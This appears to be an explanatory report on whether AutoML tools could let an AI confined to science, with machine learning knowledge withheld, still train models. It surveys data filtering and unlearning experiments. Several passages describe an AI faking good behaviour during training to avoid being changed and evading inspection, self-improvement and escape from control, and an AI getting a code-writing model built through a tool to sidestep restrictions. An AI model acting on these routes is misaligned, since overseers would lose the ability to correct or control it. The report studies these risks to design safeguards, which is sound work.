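# Automated machine learning as a substitute for an AI's own model-building expertise

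## The proposal and the argument for it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds predictive models from data without an expert to choose, tune and combine them. A chemist, for example, can load a spreadsheet of measurements, name the column she wants to predict, and get back a working model. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have suggested that an AI could use the same software.

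Some proposals would make a powerful AI safer by confining it to science. A strict version would also withhold knowledge of how to design, train, test and improve machine learning models, on the theory that an AI without that knowledge can neither improve itself nor build other AI systems. But scientists now do much of their work with trained models, so an AI that cannot make them would lack a standard scientific tool. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is one way to address this, because the AI can hand its data to software that builds the model without needing the withheld knowledge itself.

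In this report, a *restricted AI* is an AI system whose developers have confined it to scientific work and withheld ML knowledge from it. *ML knowledge* means the facts and skills used to design, train, test and improve machine learning models. A *model-building service* is any tool that takes data and a prediction task and returns a model, or the model's predictions, so that the caller need not design or train anything. Examples include AutoML programs and libraries of ready-made scientific models.

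### What goes into building a model

A materials scientist might have band gap measurements for 10,000 crystalline compounds and want to predict the band gaps of compounds nobody has made yet. The band gap is the energy, in electronvolts (eV), that an electron must gain before it can carry current. It separates insulators from conductors and determines which colours of light a solar cell can absorb.

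Her *model* is a formula that takes in a description of a compound and gives out a number. The formula contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and there may be thousands or millions of them. At the start they hold random values and the predictions are worthless. *Training* is the process of adjusting them until the predictions come close to the measurements. That requires a measure of how far off the predictions are, and the name for this measure is the *loss*. A common choice is the average squared error,

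$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ describes compound $i$, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the measurement. Suppose the model predicts 1.3 eV for silicon, 1.4 for gallium arsenide and 4.9 for diamond. The measured values are about 1.1, 1.4 and 5.5, so the squared errors are 0.04, 0 and 0.36 and the loss is about 0.13, nearly all of it from diamond. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. Training takes a small step that way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for neural networks, computes each step from a small random batch of examples to save time.

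A low training loss is weak evidence that a model predicts well, because a model with enough parameters can memorise the answers. So she holds back, say, 1,000 compounds, trains on the other 9,000, and measures the error on the 1,000, which is called the *validation score*.

Then she tries different hyperparameters and architectures. *Hyperparameters* are settings that she picks and training doesn't change, such as the step size $\eta$, the number of steps and the size of the model. The *architecture* is the layout of the formula. One architecture might take a compound as a list of elements and their proportions. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, so this model must give them the same band gap, although diamond insulates and graphite conducts. Another might take the crystal as a network of atoms with links between neighbours, so it can give the two different band gaps.

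Most practical model-building is a loop of choosing a design, training it, reading the validation score, and choosing again. Running the loop well takes ML knowledge, because a person has to guess which change to try next and notice when the score is misleadingly high, for instance because near-copies of the same compound ended up in both the training and validation data. AutoML software automates the loop. The same loop, run on text instead of crystals and with vastly more computing power, also produces the core of a large language model, which is why anyone would want to withhold ML knowledge from an AI.

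### An AI that only does science

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals, including a science-only system called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes internally) to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. The hope is that the system never builds a detailed model of human beings and so is much less able to trick them. Hubinger thought the restriction to technical problems might be acceptable, since progress on problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be very valuable on its own.

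Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a fuller case against modelling humans a year earlier, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People test it on made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the AI has a model of what humans approve of, its designs may be partly good and partly just good-looking, and the inspectors cannot separate the two because the AI has modelled their judgement. If it has no such model, the fact that a design looks good is better evidence that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call the human check in this second case an independent audit, and compare losing it to a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject.

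They also argued that a system given the wrong objective by a programming error, such as the flipped plus or minus sign in their toy example, does less damage if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns people. They conceded that it is hard to specify a task without any model of humans, since even a puzzle contains traces of whoever wrote it and a transit system is for humans to ride. They also conceded that it is unclear how to use a superhuman theorem prover to bring about a better future. They did not discuss ML knowledge.

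Hubinger came closer to it when he named a weakness of his own proposal, STEM AI. A model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Safety guarantees about one system do not carry over to the systems it makes, and he regarded this general problem as especially bad for STEM AI. Machine learning is mathematics and engineering, so his proposal excludes people as a subject but still lets the model build new AI systems.

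Scientist AI, a better-known proposal with a confusingly similar name, restricts something else. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). A system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should deal with most of the risk of losing control. Their design keeps intelligence and limits the other two. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a probability.

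The system is not restricted to particular subjects. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit developing it, describes on its *Research* web page an understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" without any preference about how the world turns out. Bengio and colleagues planned three uses for the system, including as a research tool for building smarter AIs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists cybersecurity and AI safety alongside medicine and climate change.

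Scientist AI's safety has to come from how its makers train it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the current version of this argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. They argue that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and that nothing in training steers towards them. From assumptions of this kind, they prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is small. They leave out human misuse and honest mistakes, and they note that someone could still build the predictor into an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, doubts that the method would work and predicts that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agentic systems. If the safety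 argument holds up in practice, there is less reason to keep any subject from an AI; otherwise, restricting subjects remains a fallback or a second layer of protection.

The 2025 paper also briefly describes something closer to the restricted AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a safe generalist could write synthetic training data in one field, and that developers could train a narrow AI on that data. They would choose the field so that the narrow AI has no expertise in persuasion or hacking. Such a system could be superhuman in its field and still unable to escape human control by itself. Bengio and colleagues still worry that several narrow systems acting as agents might collude, and that one might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. The second worry is Hubinger's gap again, and withholding ML knowledge is the obvious way to try to close it.

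### Why withhold machine learning as well

The more familiar reason is self-improvement, in which an AI raises its own abilities or builds a more capable successor. Bengio and colleagues argue that once an AI matches the best researchers in a laboratory, the laboratory can run many copies of it on the same computers that trained it. The copies would speed up work on the next generation, which would be better at the same research, and at some point humans may no longer be needed. Far more powerful AIs could then follow soon after those of roughly human ability, leaving little time for testing. Self-improvement is also useful for almost any goal an agent might have, so a misaligned system would have a reason to attempt it without being asked.

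Anthropic acted on a version of this worry when it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with safeguards that make the model less effective at certain AI development work. Willison, a software developer who keeps a weblog on AI, quoted the announcement, which said that the methods include altering the user's prompt and adjusting the network's internal activity, that users are not notified, and that Anthropic expected about 0.03% of traffic to be affected. He found the justification, recursive self-improvement, "pretty science-fiction". Willison (2026) also reproduced an objection from Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and educator, that Anthropic was limiting everyone else's frontier research while keeping the model for its own, which would concentrate power and let the frontier keep advancing. Fable 5 still has the knowledge but gives worse help, whereas the developers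 of a restricted AI would try to ensure that the knowledge was absent, both for themselves and for their customers.

The other reason concerns deception. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines an AI that has acquired its own goals during training and behaves well only so that training won't change it. To do this, it would have to know that it is an AI in training, how SGD works, how to tell training from deployment, what its overseers reward, and probably something about its own architecture. To survive an active search for deception, it would also need to know that people can inspect a network's internals, and roughly how they do it. Millidge thinks a system could piece most of this together from the internet, but almost certainly not from scratch. He therefore proposes leaving the relevant documents out of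 the training data. The crude version of the proposal excludes the machine learning section of the preprint server arXiv and the two main forums for alignment research, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

This is Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit in a new setting. They wanted the AI to know little about the people who judge its work, while Millidge wants it to know little about the methods used to check it. His list covers more than ML knowledge, though. A system that had never seen a machine learning paper would lack the items on SGD, architecture and inspection methods, but it might still learn from a news story that companies test their AIs before releasing them. Withholding ML knowledge alone therefore provides only part of the protection he describes.

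One of the four objections Millidge answers is that developers want AI help with alignment research. He replies that they can train a model without alignment material, screen it for safety, and only then teach it the research under close monitoring. He would still hide some information, such as the exact test protocols, from these models. The objection hardly applies to a science-only AI, which nobody means to use for alignment work. Hubinger considered this lack of alignment use a serious drawback of STEM AI, since such an AI could speed up technology in general, including whatever makes advanced AI easier to build, without improving anyone's ability to make AI safe.

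The objection that removing material from the training data would make models less capable matters more here. Training on computer code seems to help language models reason in general, and machine learning papers might do the same. Millidge would be surprised if removing the material did much harm, but he is talking about the forum posts, which are few, and explicitly excludes the machine learning papers, which a restricted AI would have to do without. He would accept whatever loss there is. He dismisses a third objection, that developers are running out of good text, because the material is a tiny fraction of datasets with trillions of words and developers already discard text for copyright reasons.

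Some documents will slip through any filter, and a very capable system might infer the rest. Millidge grants that this may be true, but says that nobody knows and that filtering is easy enough to be worth trying anyway. He guesses, without a measurement, that dropping the forums and the arXiv section would remove about 80% of the relevant text. It is also unclear that 80% is enough for ML knowledge, because the subject's basic idea is so compact. The training rule for the band-gap model fits on one line, and any AI with a good grasp of calculus and curve-fitting could arrive at it unaided. Making large models work, however, probably does depend on papers, code and years of trial and error. A commenter on the post thought that dropping whole websites was too blunt and proposed having a language model pick out narrow topics. Millidge agreed that the filter could be more selective.

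### The problem for science, and the proposed answer

Withholding model-building expertise from an AI, if it works, creates a problem for the AI's scientific work. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems in biology, begins its list of current uses of AI in research with training foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, on scientific data. Bengio and colleagues explain why physics and chemistry cannot avoid such models. The basic equations are short, but using them to compute exactly how a molecule behaves, let alone many interacting molecules, is infeasible. Researchers have to approximate, either with simulations that take a great deal of computation or with large neural networks. A restricted AI could still use the equations and simulations, but without trained models it would lose the fast approximations that let a chemist screen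 a million candidate compounds instead of a hundred.

People could build the models for it. That keeps a human in charge of each one, at the price of a queue: an AI that tests hypotheses in minutes would wait days for an engineer. The alternative is to let it call a model-building service. The case for doing so needs five premises:

1. Developers can withhold ML knowledge from an AI while its scientific ability stays.
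2. Automated tools can build the models that science needs.
3. A user without ML knowledge can use those tools well.
4. Using the tools does not teach the user ML knowledge.
5. Using the tools does not let the AI build a more capable AI.

If all five hold, the restricted AI does nearly the same science as an unrestricted one would, and its developers keep the protection they sought by restricting it.

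Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of this design as a whole. The argument here combines work that was mostly done for other purposes. Hubinger wanted to avoid modelling humans, Millidge had a general-purpose AI in mind, and people build AutoML for human users. The closest work is an experiment that is so far only a proposal. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a language model, together with the supporting knowledge that leads to it, and then asking the model to derive the result again from its remaining axioms and tools. This would test whether language models can generate knowledge or only recall it. The same procedure would be a fair test of premise 4 if the removed subject were machine learning and the remaining tools included AutoML.

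The premises can fail in different ways. If the tools build poor models (2), or if a user who has never heard of near-copies in a validation set trusts an inflated score (3), the result is bad science. That is harmful, but experiments will tend to expose it, since the new material will not have the band gap that the model predicted. A failure of premise 4 or 5 might produce no visible symptom, and the restricted AI could still be doing excellent chemistry. Premise 1 can fail because some of the knowledge remains or because scientific skill is lost. Remaining knowledge is a real concern when a model has already absorbed it, since *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that none of the techniques tested removed a significant fraction of such knowledge.

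Premises 2 and 5 also conflict. Scientists want a service that accepts many kinds of data, searches widely among designs and trains large models. Each of those features makes the service more useful to an AI trying to build a successor. A service that only fits small models to tables of measurements would be much safer to hand over, but it would be of no use to a biologist who needs a model of protein sequences.

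Keeping the AI ignorant of machine learning is not enough, because premise 5 can fail even when premise 4 holds. The AI may still have *delegated capability*, which is the ability to get work done by calling a tool when it could not do that work itself. For example, a restricted AI that never finds out what a learning rate is could still send the service a large collection of computer programs with the instruction to predict the next line. The service would return a model that writes code, and the AI would have learned nothing about machine learning.

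## Which machine learning knowledge is withheld, and whether it can be

Premise 1 is that developers can withhold ML knowledge from an AI while leaving its scientific ability intact. "ML knowledge" covers at least four different things, and an AI could have some without the others.

### Facts, skill, judgement and self-knowledge

*Facts* are what a textbook can state, such as that today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network, that they learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and that bigger models trained on more data generally do better. *Skill* is the ability to get a training run to work. When the loss suddenly shoots up during training, an engineer with this skill knows to suspect the step size, a corrupt batch of data or a faulty chip. *Research judgement* is a sense of which idea to try next when there are fifty candidates and a budget for three. *Self-knowledge*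 is knowledge of the AI's own architecture and training data, what its overseers reward and how they test it.

Self-improvement takes skill more than research judgement or factual knowledge. To build a successor, an AI has to clean a huge amount of data, spread the computation over many chips and find the bugs that appear only at scale. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 seem to rest on a similar view. The passage that Willison quotes from the model's system card gives pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and ML accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic) as examples of the work Claude should help with less, and all three are engineering. Research judgement matters more if the successor has to beat the best published recipe than if the AI can run a known recipe with more computing power. The AI also needs facts, but a few dozen pages would supply most of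 them.

An AI would want self-knowledge to edit its own network or deceive its overseers, but it could train a successor from scratch without it, because the successor can have a quite different design. Millidge mainly wants to remove self-knowledge, so his guess in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* that the loss would be small does not carry over to removing model-building skill.

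Developers withhold knowledge mostly by leaving documents out of the training data, and the four kinds of knowledge differ in how much of them is found in documents about machine learning. Nearly all the facts are found there, but only part of the skill, because much of what an engineer does to fix a failed training run would also help fix a failed climate simulation, such as reading the logs, changing one thing at a time and distrusting the data. Judgement about experiments is even less specific to machine learning. An AI that is good at science will therefore have a fair amount of both skill and judgement, whatever its developers filter out. Nobody has measured how much, but this suggests that the kinds of knowledge a filter removes most easily are the ones self-improvement needs least.

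### The machine learning that science already contains

Even the facts are hard to fence off, since science had several of them first.

Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 in a book on the orbits of comets. A chemist uses it today to calibrate an instrument. She measures how strongly five solutions of known concentration absorb light, fits a straight line through the points, and reads the concentration of an unknown sample off the line. The best line is the one that minimises the average squared error, which is the loss from the band-gap example with $f_\theta(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x$. For a straight line no repeated small steps are necessary, because algebra gives the answer at once:

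$$\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the inputs for one measurement and $y$ lists the measured values. Plenty of machine learning textbooks start here. A developer who removes the idea of choosing parameters to fit data removes the calibration curve too, and a developer who keeps it has left in the definition of training.

*Kriging*, from geostatistics, is a closer match still. It takes its name from Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer who wanted to estimate ore grades from a handful of boreholes. Suppose that two boreholes 200 metres apart contain 5 grams and 1 gram of gold per tonne, in a region that averages 2, and that the correlation between two points $d$ metres apart is $e^{-d/100}$. To estimate the grade 50 metres from the rich hole, towards the poor one, a geologist writes down the correlations between the boreholes, $K$, and between each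 borehole and the new point, $k$, and solves for the weights:

$$w=K^{-1}k=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.14\\0.14&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.61\\0.22\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.59\\0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimate is the regional average plus the weighted departures from it, $2+0.59\times3-0.14\times1\approx3.6$ grams per tonne. Machine learning researchers call the same calculation Gaussian process regression, and some AutoML programs use it to choose which hyperparameters to try next. The two fields mostly use different terms for it, so a filter that searches for "Gaussian process" would miss a mining textbook that teaches the same method.

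Numerical optimisation is widely used. To find the shape of a molecule, a chemist guesses where the atoms are, computes the force on each one, moves the atoms a little way along the forces, and repeats until the forces vanish. Force is the negative gradient of energy, so the rule is $x\leftarrow x-\eta\nabla E(x)$. The training rule for the band-gap model is the same, with loss in place of energy and parameters in place of atomic positions.

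The last case matters most for neural networks. A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which contains millions of numbers, and forecasters want to adjust that estimate until the simulation agrees with the observations. Changing each number in turn and rerunning the simulation would take millions of runs. The *adjoint method* instead runs a companion calculation backwards, from the mismatch at the end to the starting state, and finds how sensitive the mismatch is to every starting value with about as much computation as a few runs. Seismologists and aircraft designers use it as well. It computes the same thing as *backpropagation*, the standard way of getting the gradient for a neural network.

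### From the chain rule to backpropagation

A two-step function is enough to see why. Suppose that an engineer is modelling a heating element. A voltage $x$ drives a current $w_1x$, the heat grows with the square of the current, and the temperature rises by $w_2$ degrees per unit of heat:

$$u=(w_1x)^2,\qquad \hat y=w_2u.$$

She guesses $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0.5$, applies 1 volt and measures a rise of 3 degrees. Her model gives $u=4$ and $\hat y=2$, so the squared error $L=(\hat y-y)^2$ is 1. She wants to know how to change her guesses. By the chain rule, the effect of an early quantity on the error is the product of the effects along the way, so she starts at the error and works back:

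$$\frac{dL}{d\hat y}=2(\hat y-y)=-2$$

$$\frac{dL}{dw_2}=\frac{dL}{d\hat y}\cdot u=-8,\qquad \frac{dL}{du}=\frac{dL}{d\hat y}\cdot w_2=-1$$

$$\frac{dL}{dw_1}=\frac{dL}{du}\cdot 2w_1x^2=-4$$

Both gradients are negative, so she should raise both guesses. A step of size 0.01 takes them to 2.04 and 0.58, the prediction rises to about 2.41, and the error falls from 1 to 0.34. With more readings, she would add up the gradients before taking the step.

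Her model is also a neural network, with two layers of one unit each and squaring as the nonlinear step between them, and what she did is backpropagation. She worked out the $-2$ once and used it for both parameters, which is where the saving comes from. If $h_k=f_k(h_{k-1},w_k)$ is the $k$-th of $n$ steps, the general rule is

$$\lambda_n=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n},\qquad \lambda_{k-1}=\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_k,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial w_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\lambda_k.$$

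Meteorologists read $k$ as a time step and call $\lambda$ the adjoint variable, while machine learning engineers read $k$ as a layer and call $\lambda$ the backpropagated error.

A filter can't remove the mathematics of backpropagation from training data without also removing calculus, but it can remove the name, the application to neural networks, and the large body of practical findings that grew up around the method. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) wrote a filter that discards any training example containing one of ten phrases, including "backprop", "backward pass through the network" and "reverse-mode autodiff", or their translations into other major languages. The list does not include "chain rule", "gradient descent" or "adjoint". Adding them would discard much of applied mathematics.

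The practical findings may still be worth removing, and this is the best argument for premise 1. Knowing the adjoint method is not enough to know how to set a network's starting parameters so that the signal survives a hundred layers, how to raise the step size gradually at the start of a run, or how much text a model of a given size needs. Researchers had popularised backpropagation by 1986 but did not develop the transformer until 2017. An AI that knew the calculus but not the findings would have to repeat some of that work. It could probably go faster than people did, since it would have far better computers and would not need persuading to abandon failed ideas, but nobody knows how much faster.

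### Filtering the training data

The strongest evidence that filtering can remove a subject comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce language models that know biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they had the resources to train are too weak to show dangerous abilities. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and learned from web pages selected for educational value. One filter dropped every document that a classifier judged to be medical. The other worked on *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads, and either replaced each medical token with a blank or left it visible without training the model to predict it.

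Labelling single tokens takes some ingenuity, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into thousands of features with plain-language descriptions. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, extended the label to neighbouring tokens, and then trained a cheaper classifier to imitate the labels. (They fitted the last stage of that classifier with L-BFGS, an optimiser that chemists also use to relax molecules.)

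At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and a language model that judged answers to ordinary health questions rated the token-filtered models about ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. Scores on other science and the humanities did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar pattern for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with scores near chance and little loss elsewhere.

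The figure of 7,000 describes how badly the model predicts medical text, converted into computing power. It doesn't directly measure how long the model would take to learn medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by training the finished models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered baseline. A model that had gone through RMU, a leading method for scrambling unwanted knowledge after training, needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as the model trained with blanks. Filtering therefore resisted relearning much better than removal afterwards, but did not make it impossible.

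The choice between filtering tokens and filtering whole documents matters more for a science-only AI than it did for medicine. Trained models are now so common in research that a paper on battery materials may spend three paragraphs on training a neural network and the other ten pages on chemistry. A document filter has to discard the chemistry or keep the training recipe, whereas a token filter can blank out just the three paragraphs. Models can learn from such stray passages. For example, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

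The experiment was an easier test than machine learning would be, for two reasons. First, medicine has its own vocabulary, with words such as "catheter" that mark the subject, and a model that never reads them loses much of its medical knowledge. But the gradient in a paper on neural networks is the same object as the gradient in a paper on fluid flow, so a model can still learn it from the second paper if a classifier blanks it out of the first. Second, the filtering caused a small loss in biology. If filtering always does some damage to related fields, then filtering out machine learning would damage statistics, numerical analysis and scientific computing, which a restricted AI would use every day to analyse its data.

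Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness. Their classifier finds text about the unwanted subject, but the goal is to remove text that makes the model better at it, and some of that text may be about something else. They also say that filters are hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. They suspect that much larger models might pick up an ability from the few samples that slip through, which would reverse the trend towards filtering's effects growing with model size somewhere above 1.8 billion parameters. Current frontier models are far larger than that.

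The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text. After a little training, the ones that had seen blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions any more often. The designers of a restricted AI could presumably train it to decline machine learning questions in the same way, even if it knew none of the answers.

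### Two machine learning topics withheld

D'Ambrosio and colleagues removed machine learning knowledge from models to study originality, not safety. They wanted to know whether ignorance of a field makes a model more original about it, as it sometimes does for human newcomers. They made models ignorant of one topic at a time: dental hygiene, vaccination, backpropagation, or *neuroevolution*, which develops neural networks by mutation and selection. For a model of about 1 billion parameters, they filtered the topic out of all the training data and trained from scratch. That was too expensive at 7 billion, so they took a model already trained on unfiltered text and ran extra rounds of its final training stage with the topic filtered out, until its score on the topic fell below a threshold. They used both methods for neuroevolution and only the second for backpropagation.

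Each model then answered three requests for an invention, 32 times each. One of the backpropagation requests described a network as a chain of functions and asked for a way to calculate how sensitive the output is to changes in the early layers, which is close to the problem the adjoint method solves. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, expanded each idea into a proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the ideas and proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, utility and feasibility. For comparison, the unfiltered model answered the same requests, both as itself and with an instruction to pretend it had never heard of the topic.

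At 7 billion parameters, the ignorant models produced more novel ideas on dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, and they kept this advantage after Gemini had worked on the ideas. There was no significant difference on neuroevolution at 1 billion parameters or on backpropagation at 7 billion. D'Ambrosio and colleagues think that the small models were too weak for the subject and that a larger one might do better. Nautilus magazine reported that the approach failed on neuroevolution but did not mention the positive result at 7 billion parameters.

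For backpropagation, a simpler explanation may be that the model had not forgotten much. One of the sample answers D'Ambrosio and colleagues print from the filtered model recommends penalising large weights and using dropout (switching off random neurons during training), both standard remedies for overfitting. The filter covered only the word "backpropagation" and related terms, and only in the final stage. It still had some effect, since the answers differed measurably from the unfiltered model's.

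These results don't measure ML skill, because no model in the experiment trained a network or ran any code, and an idea can score well and not work. One of the printed neuroevolution ideas proposes "harmonic architecture resonance", and the model that wrote it seems to have thought the question was about buildings. Gemini turned the idea into a scheme for networks of coupled oscillators. The scores are also a poor safety test, because the rubric gives an idea that exactly matches a well-known technique only 1 to 3 points for novelty. A model that had never encountered backpropagation and derived it from the chain rule would have scored at the bottom of that scale, even though this kind of rediscovery is the outcome to watch for in a restricted AI.

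If the positive results hold up in larger models, they would slightly weaken premise 1. They would mean that a model ignorant of a field can still have ideas about it, and generating ideas is part of research judgement.

### Removing knowledge after training

No published experiment appears to have removed ML research knowledge from a model and then tested its ML skill. To do this, a laboratory could train two models on the same data, except with machine learning material filtered out for one. It would give both the same computers and the same job, such as training a small language model to a given loss, and also compare them on chemistry, physics and biology. The obstacle is expense, because both models would have to be large enough to do the job.

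The cheaper route is to *unlearn*, or remove knowledge from a finished model, but this has failed in other tests besides those mentioned earlier. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, took 170 claims from 76 papers in computer science, a field that includes machine learning, and wrote two sets of differently worded questions about them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget the answers to one set. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 94% to 58% on that set but only from 89% to 88% on the other, so the model had unlearned the answers to some questions but kept the claims.

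Stronger treatment did sometimes lower scores on the untouched questions. With claims from medical papers and a different model, another method cut correct answers on those questions from 56% to 15%, but the model's score on a broad general-knowledge exam also fell, from 65% to 47%. According to premise 1, developers can avoid this tradeoff.

Skills may be easier to switch off than facts. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes two methods that disable a skill, such as writing code or doing elementary mathematics, based on which internal units a request activates. One of them reportedly stopped the skill almost completely with negligible loss of other abilities. Neither method involves retraining, so the skill is presumably still in the network, and anyone who controls the software could turn it back on. Disabling all coding would also be far too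 broad for a scientific AI, which needs to write programs. Someone would have to find the part of coding that is specific to training models, if there is one.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, where they carried out a version of what *Unlearning as Ablation* had proposed. They chose 20 classic algorithms, none from machine learning, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to reveal nothing about one of these algorithms at a time. The model then had to solve a programming problem within a time limit that only an algorithm about as fast as the withheld one could meet. It could run its code, submit it, and get written feedback on failures.

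Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints. Success seemed to depend on difficulty. Of the 12 algorithms rated easier on a public scale for programming problems, 11 were recovered by at least one model, while none of the six hardest were. Even these successes may partly reflect leftover memory, since the unlearning was imperfect. Zhao and colleagues also tried a much lighter intervention, leaving the networks alone and only blocking the models from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average, but the models still solved more than nine in ten of the problems at least once. So a filter that removes only names hinders models of this size but doesn't stop them.

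When given a hint in the form of a step-by-step description in ordinary language, the two models that reason at length before answering recovered all 20 algorithms at least once, and their average success rates rose from about a third to nearly three quarters. A chapter on the adjoint method is almost such a description of backpropagation, lacking only the remark that the steps of the simulation can be the layers of a network. A restricted AI with a proper education in physics would already have this hint, and would probably reason much better than a 12-billion-parameter model.

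The side effects varied by model and by algorithm. One of the 4-billion-parameter models fell from 81% to 77% on a mathematics competition. The 12-billion-parameter model fell from 82% to 68% on average after a single algorithm was removed, and to 46% in the worst case, when the algorithm was a routine for reversing a step in data compression. Removing an entire research field from a finished model would presumably do more damage. Filtering the data before training seems to do less, but the developers have to decide in advance what counts as machine learning, and they would have to train the model again to correct a mistake in the list.

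## Fixed pipelines that choose and tune standard models

Premise 2 is that automated tools can build the models science needs. It is easiest to test on data tables, with a row for each object and a column for each measurement, because programmers have been automating model-building for such tables for more than a decade. Most of their programs are *fixed pipelines*, in which the makers set the steps and the candidate models in advance and the caller can't change them.

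Suppose a restricted AI has measurements of how well 5,000 compounds dissolve in water, and wants to predict the solubility of 200,000 untested ones. It has calculated 40 *descriptors* for each compound, which are numbers such as the molecular weight and the number of rings. Chemists record solubility on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 on that scale means the predicted solubility is off by a factor of ten.

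Choosing the descriptors takes knowledge of chemistry, which the AI has, and the service cannot make up for a bad choice. Any model will give the same prediction for two compounds with the same 40 descriptor values, as with diamond and graphite in the band-gap example.

### Choosing a model by its validation error

Most standard models for tables are built from *decision trees*. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether the molecular weight is above 300, with a predicted number at the end of each path. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. Other candidates include small neural networks and the straight-line fit that chemists use for calibration.

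Every one of these has hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and how many questions each may contain. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, wrote the whole choice as a single minimisation:

$$(A,\lambda)^{*}\in\underset{A\in\mathcal A,\ \lambda\in\Lambda_A}{\arg\min}\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal L\big(A_\lambda,\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big).$$

Here $A$ is an algorithm from the menu $\mathcal A$, $\lambda$ is one combination of its settings, and $\mathcal L$ is the validation loss. The program splits the data into $k$ equal parts, called folds. It trains on all but one fold, measures the error on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. With eight folds, each round trains on 4,375 compounds and tests on 625. The program then selects the pair $(A,\lambda)$ with the lowest average error.

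Trying every combination of algorithm and settings takes too much computation. Five algorithms with four settings each, and five possible values per setting, make $5\times5^4=3{,}125$ candidates, so eight-fold cross-validation on a single table would take 25,000 training runs.

Thornton and colleagues made the problem easier to search by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, whose value determines which of the others matter. For example, the number of trees is irrelevant if the chosen algorithm fits a straight line. A method that tunes hyperparameters can then choose the algorithm as well. Their program covered all 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free machine learning package, the simplest of which ignores the inputs and always predicts the most common class.

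### Searching without trying everything

*Bayesian optimisation* spends a little computation on deciding which candidate to train next, and it works like this:

1. Train a few candidates and record their validation errors.
2. Fit a second, much cheaper model to those records. It predicts the error of an untried candidate from its settings, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use the cheap model to score many untried candidates and pick the most promising.
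4. Train that candidate, add its error to the records, and return to step 2 until the time runs out.

A common score in step 3 is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best error so far, with failures counted as zero. If the cheap model predicts an error of $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the best error so far is $c_{\min}$, then

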